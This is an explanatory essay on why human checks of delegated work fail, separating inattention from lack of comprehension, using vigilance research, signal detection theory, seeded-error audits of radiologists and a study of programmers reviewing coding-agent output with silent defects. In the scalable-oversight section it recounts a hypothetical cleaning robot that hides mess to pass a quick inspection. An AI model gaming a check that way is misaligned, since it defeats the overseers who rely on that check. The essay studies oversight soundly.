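# How human oversight fails when people delegate out of boredom and when they delegate out of incomprehension

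## Two reasons people stop checking delegated work

Human oversight means having a person check work done by someone or something else and step in when it is wrong. Radiologists check scans that software has marked as suspicious, auditors check company accounts, and programmers check code that AI systems write. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) report in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that many fields now regard oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard, but that it fails easily. A check can fail because it is tedious and the checker stops looking, or because the checker looks but cannot judge the work, and both can happen to the same person in one afternoon.

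A programmer is working with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software by itself once it has a goal. Before the agent runs a command or changes a file, it shows a permission prompt asking the programmer to approve that action. The commands are short, such as listing the files in a folder, running the tests, or deleting a temporary directory. The programmer could read any of them in two seconds and would recognize a dangerous one, but after about thirty prompts starts clicking "approve" without reading. An hour later, the agent returns four hundred lines of code for reconciling customers' bills. The programmer reads the code twice and cannot follow how half of it works, but accepts it because the tests pass.

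The scene is invented, but people report both halves of it. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, calls the first half "approval fatigue" in its engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed twelve regular users of generative AI before running an experiment with hidden faults in an agent's code. Some of the twelve described approving commands without examining them. One, who knew when this was happening, said, "It is more of a discipline problem." A participant in the experiment described the second half: "I understood the expected output but not all of the implementation." That participant accepted the code and ran the test cases.

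The careless click is an attention failure because the checker could have recognised the error by looking properly. If the billing code contains a fault, accepting it is a comprehension failure, since the programmer read the code twice but could not have recognised the fault. A reminder to read carefully might help with the commands, but it would do little for the billing code.

### Delegating the work and delegating the check

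Handing a task to a machine doesn't settle who checks the result. Gaube and colleagues separate a task layer, where the work happens, from an oversight layer, where people monitor the work and intervene. In their hospital example, the task layer contains software that checks head scans for bleeding and the radiologists or emergency doctors who use it. The oversight layer contains a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses and a safety officer who watches for drift in the software's performance. One person can have a role in both layers, as the programmer does.

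When people delegate a task, they remain responsible for checking it unless they delegate that too, and they often hand over part of the checking without quite deciding to. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, one participant mostly copied the instructions to the agent and asked it to handle edge cases, the unusual inputs on which code tends to break. Another had the agent write the tests and then ran them. Both had delegated some of the evaluation along with the programming. The researchers do not treat this as a mistake in itself, but argue that its value depends on whether the person understands what the tests cover and leave out, and can interpret the results. Asking the agent that wrote the code to "check" it can look like verification without adding any independent judgement.

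A company can also openly move the check from users to software. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic announced that a classifier, a program that sorts proposed actions into allowed and blocked, would replace most permission prompts. Users had been approving 97% of permission prompts. With a classifier, an auditor knows what does the checking and can test how well it works. When a person approves by reflex, nobody checks the action, but the log still records a human approval. This case is harder for an auditor because the log looks the same whether or not the person checked.

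### The two-factor model

When a person does still hold the check, catching an error takes two steps. They have to look properly, and then they have to recognise what is wrong. In symbols, with *a* for the chance of attending and *r* for the chance of recognising the error when attending:

chance of catching an error = *a* × *r*

Suppose three reviewers each receive 100 faulty pieces of code, and each catches 27.

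| Reviewer | Looks properly at | Recognises the fault when looking | Catches | Would catch by always looking | Would catch by always recognising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bored expert | 30 | 90% | 27 | 90 | 30 |
| Diligent novice | 90 | 30% | 27 | 30 | 90 |
| Tired generalist | 52 | 52% | 27 | 52 | 52 |

A manager who knows only the catch rate cannot tell the expert from the novice. If shorter shifts got the expert to look every time, the expert would catch 90 faults, more than three times as many as before. The same shifts would help the novice catch only three more. Each extra percentage point of attention adds *r* percentage points to the catch rate, so more attention barely helps a checker who recognises almost no faults.

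The formula is ordinary conditional probability and holds as long as nobody catches a fault without looking. The last two columns of the table require a stronger assumption, that the faults a reviewer skipped were no harder to catch than the ones they examined. If the expert skips the long, tangled files first, they would catch fewer than 90 faults even if they looked at everything.

Several fields make a similar distinction. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, name four conditions that an effective overseer must meet. One is self-control, which includes the ability to stay attentive. In their example, a person oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, and so little happens that a normal person's attention would wander. Another is epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to see a risk and know what would reduce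 it. Gaube and colleagues likewise separate noticing a cue from interpreting it.

Research on industrial inspection offers an older, quantitative version of this distinction. It splits an inspector's job into search (finding the suspicious spot) and decision (judging what the spot is). Ghylin, Drury and Schwaninger tested this model in *Two-component model of security inspection* with 416 airport screeners, who each judged 40 X-ray images of bags, half of them containing an improvised bomb. They plotted the share of bombs detected against the time taken. On the rising part of the curve, which they call resource-limited, more time brings more detections. Where the curve flattens, the process is data-limited, meaning that a screener who still misjudges the image already has all the information it can provide. The model fitted the screeners' data fairly well, with an average r² above 0.8, where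 1 would be a perfect fit.

That is decent but indirect support for treating the two steps as separate, because the researchers inferred search and decision from response times and did not track anyone's eyes. Search also involves more than attention, since a screener can search hard and still run out of time. Screeners who had practised on a computer training program took 5.7 seconds on average to report a bomb, against 9.1 seconds for the others. They were quicker at both searching and deciding, which makes it harder to match each remedy to a single factor. Learning what bombs look like may have helped them find the right place to look.

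### One name for both problems

AI researchers have used the term "scalable oversight" for both too little checking and too little understanding. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses it in the first sense, where the designer knows what a good result is, or can find out, but doesn't have time to check often. Its running example is a robot that cleans an office. Ideally, the designer would train the robot on how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. That would take too long for every training example, so the designer relies on signs that are quick to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor, and the robot can satisfy that one by hiding the mess. In the terms of the model, *r* is high and *a* is low, but *a* is low because checking takes too long rather than because the designer is bored. The paper mostly suggests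 ways to get more out of a few careful evaluations, for instance by having the robot learn which quick signs predict the user's detailed verdict.

Six years later, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined the term as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task needs. The paper cites the 2016 work, but the difficulty has changed, since an evaluator with unlimited time might still be unable to tell whether the work is right.

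Their own experiment included both a shortage of knowledge and a shortage of time. One task used exam questions, many of which require specialised knowledge. The other gave participants five minutes for questions about a story of some 5,000 words, which normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Without help, participants answered 57% of the exam questions and 49% of the story questions correctly. Published estimates for capable people are about 90% on the exams and 94% on the stories without the time limit. More time would presumably close much of the gap on the stories, but it would do far less on the exams for someone who has never studied the subject.

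The term's history includes both definitions. A survey, *AI Alignment* (2023), traces scalable oversight to both the high cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of what AI systems do. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) later used the term to mean weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones. Anyone borrowing a technique from this literature therefore needs to know which problem it was meant to solve, because collecting human judgments more cheaply does not make them better informed.

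### Hits, misses and false alarms

The two-factor model deals only with faulty items. Checkers also see fault-free ones, usually many more of them, and how they handle those is informative too. Psychologists use signal detection theory, which they first developed for judgements about faint sights and sounds, to describe how people judge both kinds. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) gives a short introduction to the theory.

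Reporting a faulty item is a hit, and letting one through is a miss. Reporting a sound item is a false alarm, and letting one through is a "correct rejection", because the checker rejects the idea that something is wrong. Each item gives the checker some evidence of a fault. Faulty items give more on average, but the two ranges overlap, so some sound items look worse than some faulty ones. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, so it measures how well an attentive checker can tell faulty items from sound ones. The response criterion is the amount of evidence the checker requires before reporting an item.

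A catch rate is just a hit rate, and it falls either when sensitivity drops or when the criterion gets stricter. False alarms help to separate the two. As Skinner and Giesbrecht explain, a loss of sensitivity lowers hits and raises false alarms, while a stricter criterion lowers both. The usual measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Take two reviewers who both catch 27% of faults. If one wrongly reports 1% of sound items, their d′ is about 1.7. If the other wrongly reports 15%, their d′ is about 0.4. The first can tell good code from bad reasonably well and is slow to complain. The second is not far from guessing.

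This method depends on counting false alarms. When a checker hardly ever raises one, the false alarm rate can't fall much further, so a stricter criterion can't be told apart from a loss of sensitivity. Skinner and Giesbrecht make this point about laboratory tasks with rare targets, but it applies equally to a reviewer who approves nearly everything.

Another difficulty is lapses, moments when a reviewer's attention is elsewhere and their response does not depend on the item shown. A reviewer who lapses half the time, and approves everything during a lapse, will halve both their hits and their false alarms. In the totals, this resembles a strict criterion, which means flagging an item only when the evidence of a fault is strong. Blatant faults reveal the difference, because a strict but attentive reviewer still stops a command that would wipe the disk, while a reviewer in a lapse lets it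 run.

*r* therefore depends on the reviewer's criterion as well as on sensitivity, so it doesn't measure comprehension alone. A reviewer may understand the code thoroughly and still let a fault through because the evidence seemed too weak to justify a complaint.

### Seeing the fault and not reporting it

Some checkers look, recognise a fault with certainty, and don't report it. This is neither an attention failure nor a comprehension failure, and accountants have long allowed for it. *Measuring audit quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, quotes the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo's 1981 definition of audit quality as the joint probability that the auditor discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it. Discovery takes both attention and recognition, and the chance that the checker reports what they have recognised is a third factor in that probability.

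A fourth reviewer might look properly at 90 of the 100 faulty items, recognise 81 of the faults, and report a third of those, which is again 27. Longer breaks or a training course would not help this reviewer much.

Sterz and colleagues address this problem with another of their four conditions, fitting intentions, which requires that the overseer want to reduce the risk. (The remaining condition, causal power, requires that the overseer be able to change something, which a broken stop button would prevent.) Gaube and colleagues include both authority and willingness among the things an overseer needs to intervene. Ordinary rules can make overseers afraid or reluctant to do so. Sterz and colleagues suggest that where overseers must file a report every time they override a system, a rule meant to make them accountable, some will let a doubtful output stand because they expect to have trouble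 justifying the override.

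## Finding out which failure a check has

An auditor can tell the two failures apart by planting faults in the work. The auditor counts how many the checkers catch on ordinary days, then gives the same people similar faults with plenty of time and a good reason to look. If they still miss the faults, telling them to concentrate won't help. If they now catch nearly all of them, they know enough already, and something about the routine is making them miss faults.

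A planted fault of this kind is a seeded error. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Collect faults ranging from blatant to subtle, along with sound items that look equally ordinary.
2. Slip them into routine work a few at a time, and record both catches and false alarms.
3. Give the same checkers a matched set when they are rested. Warn them that it contains faults, reward them for accuracy and set no time limit.
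4. Compare the two sets of results separately for each level of obviousness.

The checkers should use the same screens and tools in both sessions. If they get a better display in the second, they may improve only because the old display didn't show the fault. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between whether the cues to a problem are available to an overseer and whether the overseer can detect them.

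### Planting cancers in a screening clinic

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, did something close to this at an urban hospital's breast screening service. Over nine months they added 100 old mammograms to the ordinary queue, 50 with cancer and 50 without. Each case carried an invented name and went to one of fourteen radiologists, who had agreed to take part but learned that a case was a test only when they tried to file an abnormal report on it. Nine months after the clinic phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory over about three hours.

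The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the fifteen cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. Lack of skill is unlikely to explain the seven misses, although most of the clinic readings came from radiologists who did not take part in the laboratory session.

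The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. Taken at face value, these figures give a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory. The laboratory readers seem to have told the images apart somewhat better and to have been more willing to report something.

Evans and colleagues attribute the extra misses to rarity. Cancer appears in about 0.3% of ordinary screening cases, and the planted cases raised that only to about 1%, but half the laboratory cases had cancer. The laboratory readers also knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. The researchers doubt that motivation explains the result, since people should try harder when the patients seem real. They could not isolate the effect of rarity, because radiologists would have noticed if 10% of the clinic's patients had cancer, and a laboratory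 session with a realistic cancer rate would have needed thousands of normal cases. Auditors in other fields will have to accept a similar compromise.

Seeds must be harmless. The researchers blocked the test cases from any official interpretation, and a dangerous command planted in front of a programmer must do nothing if the programmer approves it. Seeds should also be rare, because frequent ones make people more alert. That is useful as a remedy but spoils the measurement.

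An auditor who can't plant faults can review the ones that got through. Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and Zappa (1995), in *The detectability of breast cancer by screening mammography*, reviewed the earlier mammograms of 134 breast cancer patients who had been cleared at a previous screening. They classed 12% as screening errors and 26% as showing minimal signs. In 54%, the earlier images showed no sign of cancer, so neither a more alert reader nor a better trained one could have caught it. Hindsight affects these classifications. Evans and colleagues cite miss rates from 10% to 35% in such reviews, depending on whether the reviewer already knew about the later cancer.

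### The psychometric function

Varying the obviousness of the errors separates causes that a single catch rate mixes together. Psychologists plot the chance of a report against the strength of the signal and call the resulting curve a psychometric function. For a check, the formula is

P(flag | x) = g + (1 − g − l) · F(x)

where x is how obvious the error is, and P(flag | x) is the chance that the checker flags an item with an error that obvious. F(x) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The other two terms limit its range: g is the chance of a flag when there is nothing at all to see, and l is the share of errors that get through however obvious they are. Wichmann and Hill, in *The Psychometric Function II*, treat F as the psychological mechanism of interest and the two limits as the product of other factors.

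Suppose g is 0.02 and l is 0.38. The checker then flags 2% of items with no visible error, 32% of errors halfway up the curve, and at most 62% of the most glaring errors. A checker who lapses 40% of the time and flags 5% of items at random during a lapse would produce these limits (0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 and 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38). Someone who approves by reflex flags almost nothing during a lapse, so l nearly equals the lapse rate.

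When checkers miss blatant errors, the curve levels off too low, which points to lapses. *Fitting the psychometric function* also mentions equipment failure as a cause, which in code review could be a viewer that collapses the changed lines. A shallow slope points to low sensitivity, because making an error more obvious barely helps the checker tell it from sound work. If the whole curve moves sideways but keeps its shape, the criterion has changed, and an error has to be more obvious than before for the checker to flag it.

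Hit and false-alarm rates alone cannot separate these causes. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley point out in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* that these two measurements are too few to estimate four unknowns: sensitivity, criterion, lapse rate and the rate of guessing during lapses.

Their own experiment shows how graded items help. They analysed data from 180 people who imagined they were cybersecurity officers. Four numbers appeared every 1.5 seconds, and participants pressed a key if the numbers seemed to come from malicious activity (average 510) rather than normal activity (average 490). An attentive person mostly errs when the four numbers average close to that person's cutoff, whereas during a lapse errors are equally common whatever the numbers are. The researchers used this difference to estimate lapses from the responses alone. Hits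 and false alarms hardly changed over the session, but the model indicated that people became more accurate at judging the numbers and lapsed slightly more often.

McCarley and Yamani's *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* had earlier used such curves with 99 young adults doing a visual task. It found evidence of a stricter criterion, reduced sensitivity and more frequent lapses, all in the same data.

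An auditor who wants to estimate the lapse rate needs to seed some very easy errors, because they can't tell from subtle ones alone whether people are looking. According to the documentation of the Palamedes Toolbox, software for fitting these curves, the data contain almost no information about the lapse rate unless some trials lie near the top of the curve.

Laboratory researchers can measure x directly, but there is no unit for how obvious a bug is. An auditor can instead try each fault on a separate panel of attentive checkers and use the share who catch it. People also have to agree on what counts as a fault. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to unfair AI outputs as well as inaccurate ones, and an auditor would first have to settle which outputs are unfair.

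### A worked example

Suppose an auditor plants 100 blatant and 100 subtle errors in routine work. The checkers catch 40 of the blatant ones and 20 of the subtle ones. In the attentive session, with a matched set of errors, they catch 95 blatant ones and 50 subtle ones.

If the checkers looked properly at everything in the attentive session, those results give their recognition rates, 0.95 and 0.50. The catch rate is attention multiplied by recognition, so dividing the routine rate by the recognition rate gives attention:

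- blatant errors: 0.40 / 0.95 ≈ 0.42
- subtle errors: 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40

The two estimates agree, as expected if the checkers are not paying attention about 60% of the time, whatever they are checking. The auditor can also use these figures to sort the misses.

| What happened in routine work | Blatant errors | Subtle errors |
|---|---|---|
| Caught | 40 | 20 |
| Did not look, but would have recognised it (attention failure) | 55 | 30 |
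| Looked, but did not recognise it (comprehension failure) | 2 | 20 |
| Did not look, and would not have recognised it | 3 | 30 |

Nearly all the missed blatant errors are attention failures, but people miss subtle errors both because they don't look and because they don't recognise what they see. Getting people to look every time would raise subtle catches from 20 to 50. Teaching them to recognise every subtle error would raise catches to 40 if they still looked only 40% of the time. Catching the other 30 requires both remedies, so either one alone would leave at least half of the subtle errors uncaught.

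Other teams could also catch 60 of 200 errors in routine work, but for different reasons. Each arrow in this table runs from a team's result in routine work to its result when its reviewers are attentive.

| Team | Blatant errors caught | Subtle errors caught | False alarms per 100 sound items | Likely problem in routine work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 → 95 | 20 → 50 | 4 → 10 | Lapses |
| B | 55 → 95 | 5 → 50 | 0 → 10 | Stricter criterion |
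| C | 40 → 42 | 20 → 21 | 10 → 10 | Not recognising the errors |

Team A is the team in the worked example. Team B's catches of subtle errors fall by a much larger share than its catches of blatant ones, which lapses would not explain. Skimming everything could also make a team miss mostly subtle errors, but its false alarms would not necessarily fall. Team C misses most of the blatant errors even when it tries, so a low ceiling in routine work points to lapses only if the errors are blatant to the checkers.

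Team B's strictness isn't necessarily a mistake. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formula for the best threshold, stated as how many times likelier the evidence should be under a fault than under sound work before the checker flags it:

β* = [P(sound) / P(faulty)] × [(value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

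If 1 item in 100 is faulty and the second fraction is 1/50, because misses are so harmful, β* is about 2. If half the items are faulty, as in the Evans laboratory session, β* drops to 0.02. A sensible checker would flag items far more readily in the second case without being any more attentive. The auditor should keep the proportion of faults similar in both sessions where possible, and otherwise use the false alarms to see how far the criterion moved.

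The estimate of 0.4 also assumes that the checkers attended fully in the second session. This can be partly tested, since they could not have caught 95% of the blatant errors without looking at no fewer than 95% of them. The estimate further assumes that the checkers learned nothing between sessions that made the errors easier to recognise, that the seeded errors resemble real ones, and that people are as likely to look at hard errors as at easy ones. If the last assumption is false, the two attention estimates will differ.

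A checker who spots a fault in routine work may keep quiet to avoid an argument but will probably report it in a test, where nobody argues, so the calculation will count this reluctance as an attention failure. Asking checkers privately afterwards what they noticed would help to separate reluctance from inattention. The improvement in the attentive session also does not show which change produced it. The auditor can test whether checkers simply lacked time before by running another session in which only the time limit changes.

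Even with 100 errors of each kind, the estimates are imprecise. The attention estimate from the blatant errors has a 95% range of roughly 0.33 to 0.54, and the one from the subtle errors about 0.26 to 0.62. With ten of each, the comparison is nearly worthless. Small sets also tend to produce hit rates of exactly 0% or 100%, for which d′ is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes the usual correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of errors, so 10 out of 10 becomes 10.5 out of 11.

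### An experiment with silent defects

An October 2026 experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues contains the first half of this procedure. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each had six short programming tasks to do with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, a fault in work that looks right and passes the visible tests. In another two the code was correct, and in the remaining two it visibly failed the tests. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functionality. One person did nothing on their last silent-defect task, which left 71 silent-defect attempts to analyse.

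In the billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero. The researchers recorded how far participants got on each silent-defect task.

| Stage reached | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) | Total (71 tasks) |
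|---|---|---|---|
| Checked beyond the required tests | 33 | 32 | 65 |
| Examined a risk relevant to the task | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| Repaired the defect | 10 | 18 | 28 |

Participants repaired 39% of the defects, in two cases without passing through the middle stages. They relied on the required tests alone in only six tasks. In 23, they did something more, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to check its code, but nothing aimed at a particular risk. In five tasks they investigated a plausible risk that was not the actual problem, and in another five they produced output that exposed the defect but did not see what it meant. In four, they recognised the defect but failed to repair it.

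Beginners repaired 16.7% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and participants rated their own proficiency. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Most people who missed a defect were confident in their work, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures.

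Between the rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. The repair rate then rose from 27.8% to 51.4%, even though people were no more likely to go beyond the required tests. One participant said the results "made me think there might be a trap", and checked more thoroughly in the second round. By that account, the first round was partly a failure of attention, which a warning reduced. But participants had also practised and seen what kinds of faults the agent made, so they may have become better at recognising them. After adjusting for differences between tasks, the researchers found clear improvements in recognition and repair, but not in whether people examined a relevant risk or produced revealing evidence.

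A visible failure may also have prompted closer checking for a short time. Participants repaired 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and the researchers call the finding suggestive.

The study cannot fully separate effort from skill because it has no session in which the same people look for defects they know are there, while rested and rewarded for accuracy. Someone who reruns the supplied example may not want to spend more time, or may not know what else to test. The five who overlooked revealing output could have misunderstood it or barely glanced at it. The interviews offer some support for both explanations. One participant said "these tasks felt low stakes", while another had not understood all of the code. The difference between beginners and advanced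 programmers suggests that skill mattered, but the two groups may also have differed in how much they cared about getting the code right.

The visible failures do not measure lapses either. A comment beside the failed tests explained what was wrong, so participants could find the fault without looking for one. To measure lapses, a seeded error would need to be obvious in the code but still pass the tests.

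An auditor who grades seeded faults by intuition could easily misjudge how hard they are to repair. Participants repaired the billing defect in 9 of 12 attempts, but only 1 of 12 repaired a scheduling program that merged back-to-back classes because it used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than". The researchers had not seen this difference in their pilot.

### Approval rates, time and confidence

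Many organisations will want to avoid seeding and use the records they already have. Approval rates are the easiest to collect but hard to interpret without knowing how many items deserved approval. If 3% of the actions that Claude Code users saw were bad, a perfect checker would have matched their 97% approval rate, and so would someone who refused 3% at random. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes the related point that people who use AI advice can be equally accurate, or agree with the AI equally often, and still have different thresholds for acting on evidence. An approval rate is much more useful when it covers only seeded errors, because all of them should be refused.

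Time per item is a somewhat better measure. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants averaged 10.8 minutes on silent-defect tasks when they found and fixed the defect, and 5.8 minutes when they did not. Some of the extra time presumably went on the repair, so the difference does not prove that slower checking finds more defects. Comparing times between tasks can also be misleading, since people spent 8.7 minutes on the scheduling task, where nearly everyone missed the defect, and 6.1 on the billing task, where most caught it. Time is most useful for identifying reviews that were too short, such as four hundred lines approved in five seconds, because a long review could reflect careful work, confusion or an interruption.

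Keyboard activity isn't a good sign of checking either. Participants spent 62% of their time not typing on tasks where they repaired the defect, compared with 43% on tasks where they didn't. They may have been reading or thinking during those pauses. Measuring engagement by clicks and keystrokes could therefore rank the better reviewers lower.

The researchers learned very little from confidence ratings, which averaged between 3.8 and 4.5 out of 5 on every task while the repair rate ranged from 8% to 75%. People did not get noticeably better at judging their own work after seeing their results. Thoroughness ratings were more informative when compared with the same person's other ratings. The sixteen people who repaired one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the one they repaired. Such a comparison could help a reviewer notice when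 they have been less careful than usual, but it would not help a manager compare two reviewers, because people who generally rated themselves as more thorough did not check more than others.

### Where the eyes went

General measures of eye movement did not work well in the coding study, even though eye tracking seems to record directly whether somebody looked, which the other indicators do not. Across all participants, those who repaired a defect fixed their gaze on fewer points per minute, but when the researchers compared the same person's successes and failures, the successes had more. Heart and breathing measurements from a smartwatch did not distinguish successes from failures at all.

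Radiology researchers have had more success because they can ask whether the reader looked at the exact spot where the abnormality was. In 1978, Kundel, Nodine and Carmody divided missed lung nodules on chest X-rays into three classes. Brunyé, Drew and colleagues (2019) describe the method in *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*:

- A search error means that the reader's gaze never landed near the nodule. These were about 30% of the misses.
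- A recognition error means that the gaze landed there for less than 600 milliseconds, supposedly too briefly to pick the nodule out from the background. These were about 25%.
- A decision error means that the reader looked for longer and still did not report the nodule. These were about 45%.

On these figures, radiologists had looked at about 70% of the nodules they missed. The division between search errors and the other two types is a poor match for the division between attention and comprehension failures. Brunyé and colleagues report that novices are more easily drawn to conspicuous features with no diagnostic importance, so a reader may miss the right spot because they don't know where to look. A brief glance could reflect haste or a failure to see anything unusual. A reader who studies a nodule for three seconds and dismisses it might lack knowledge, or might have a strict criterion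 for reporting one.

The line between recognition and decision errors is especially doubtful. A long look may mean that the reader has recognised something, or that they are struggling to make sense of it. Other researchers have set the threshold at 1,000 milliseconds instead of 600. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, object that any single cut-off may be wrong because different abnormalities take different amounts of time to recognise.

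The proportions also change with the kind of image and the way people search it. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* reports that decision errors are the most common kind on chest X-rays but relatively rare on chest CT scans, which consist of many slices. In virtual 3D examinations of the colon, search errors almost disappear. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance in lung cancer* reports that on CT, search errors made up 60% of the errors of "scanners", who look across each slice before moving on, and 30% of those of "drillers", who keep their eyes on one area while scrolling through the slices. An auditor therefore can't apply the 1978 percentages to another kind of check.

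Asking readers to speak while they work gives more direct evidence of what they noticed. Adamo and colleagues describe a study in which radiologists talked through their search of chest X-rays. Their comments suggested fewer decision errors than their gaze timing did. They also became less likely to miss a second abnormality after finding a first, which suggests that talking made them search more deliberately than usual.

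## How monotony wears down attention

People who watch for something that rarely happens tend to miss more of it the longer they watch. During the Second World War, British aircrews hunted German submarines over the Bay of Biscay by looking for small blips on radar screens. The crews were well trained and motivated, but they missed more blips as their watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why, and the experiments he published in 1948 began the laboratory study of vigilance.

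### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth built a simplified radar display in which a line like a clock hand moved around a blank white background in regular jumps. Observers had to report its occasional double jumps. National Academies Press' *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that detections fell by about 10% after half an hour, then declined more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. This decline in the detection of rare signals during a monitoring task is called the vigilance decrement. In later experiments, it was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15.

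Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline. Observers who took a break after the first half hour recovered fully. Telling people how well they were doing reduced or removed the decline, but urging them to be especially attentive had no effect, as Klein and Feltmate (2025) recount in *The vigilance decrement*. According to a history by Noyes, amphetamines also helped for a short time.

A telephone call an hour into the session also helped, although the caller only encouraged the observer to try harder. Since urging people to pay attention did nothing elsewhere, the call probably helped by breaking the monotony. Klein and Feltmate describe a later experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced missed signals and the slowing of responses.

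### What declines

An observer who reports fewer signals may have become worse at recognising them, may want more evidence before reporting one, or may have stopped looking. Researchers had proposed all three explanations by 1963. Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that observers lose sensitivity, while Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that they adopt a stricter criterion. Jerison and Pickett argued that observers repeatedly decide whether to attend to the display.

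For some years, monotony seemed to reduce people's sensitivity to signals only in certain tasks. In a 1979 experiment, Raja Parasuraman had people listen either for a tone hidden in a burst of noise or for a tone slightly louder than the usual one, at 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Sensitivity fell only for the louder tone at the faster rate, where listeners had to remember the usual loudness and compare quickly. Hits and false alarms fell in all four conditions, which suggests that listeners became more reluctant to report a tone in every condition. In 1995, See and colleagues combined 138 conditions from 42 studies and found much more widespread losses of sensitivity, with an average effect size of 0.71.

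Some of those losses may come from the way researchers calculate sensitivity (d′). Suppose an observer catches 80% of signals and raises false alarms on 1% of other events, which gives a d′ of about 3.2. If the observer then spends half the time daydreaming and reporting nothing, the rates drop to 40% and 0.5%. The calculated d′ falls to about 2.3, a loss of more than a quarter, even though the observer judges just as well as before when looking. A stricter criterion can also cause an apparent loss of sensitivity when false alarms are already rare.

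Thomson, Besner and Smilek tested this second possibility in 2016. Their participants read a series of words and reported any that named a four-legged animal. One group also saw occasional lures, which named creatures without four legs and were easier to report by mistake. When the researchers compared only targets and lures, the criterion became stricter over time but sensitivity did not fall. Fraulini and colleagues (2017) replied in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings* that the experiment was unsuitable for measuring either sensitivity or the criterion in a vigilance task. Klein and Feltmate accept that lapses and rare false alarms can create spurious losses of sensitivity, but they don't think this justifies concluding that real losses never happen.

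Researchers can avoid this problem by fitting a psychometric function. In *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (2021), 99 participants spent 20 minutes judging whether the gap between two dots was wider than a set standard. The study compared the first four minutes with the last four and found all three kinds of change. McCarley and Yamani had outlined the design in *Hierarchical Bayesian Psychometric Curves Reveal Mechanisms of The Vigilance Decrement* (2020).

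Other researchers soon questioned the loss of sensitivity. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms* (Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez, 2022) applied the same method to existing data from 553 people who had to notice when an arrow was slightly out of place. The criterion and the lapse rate changed, but sensitivity did not. The paper suggests that McCarley and Yamani's participants gradually forgot the standard gap but saw the dots as well as before. In *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, 356 people judged gaps at a fast pace against moving visual noise, conditions chosen to encourage a loss of sensitivity. The study found decisive evidence against such a loss.

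| Study | People | Stricter criterion | More lapses | Lower sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCarley and Yamani | 99 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Román-Caballero and colleagues | 553 | Yes | Yes | No |
| *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* | 356 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gyles and colleagues | 180 | No | Yes | No, it improved |

McCarley and Yamani also took part in two replications that weakened their finding. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley (2021), in *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, found decisive evidence of more lapses but only anecdotal evidence of lower sensitivity. Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, attributed most of the decrement to lapses and changes in criterion.

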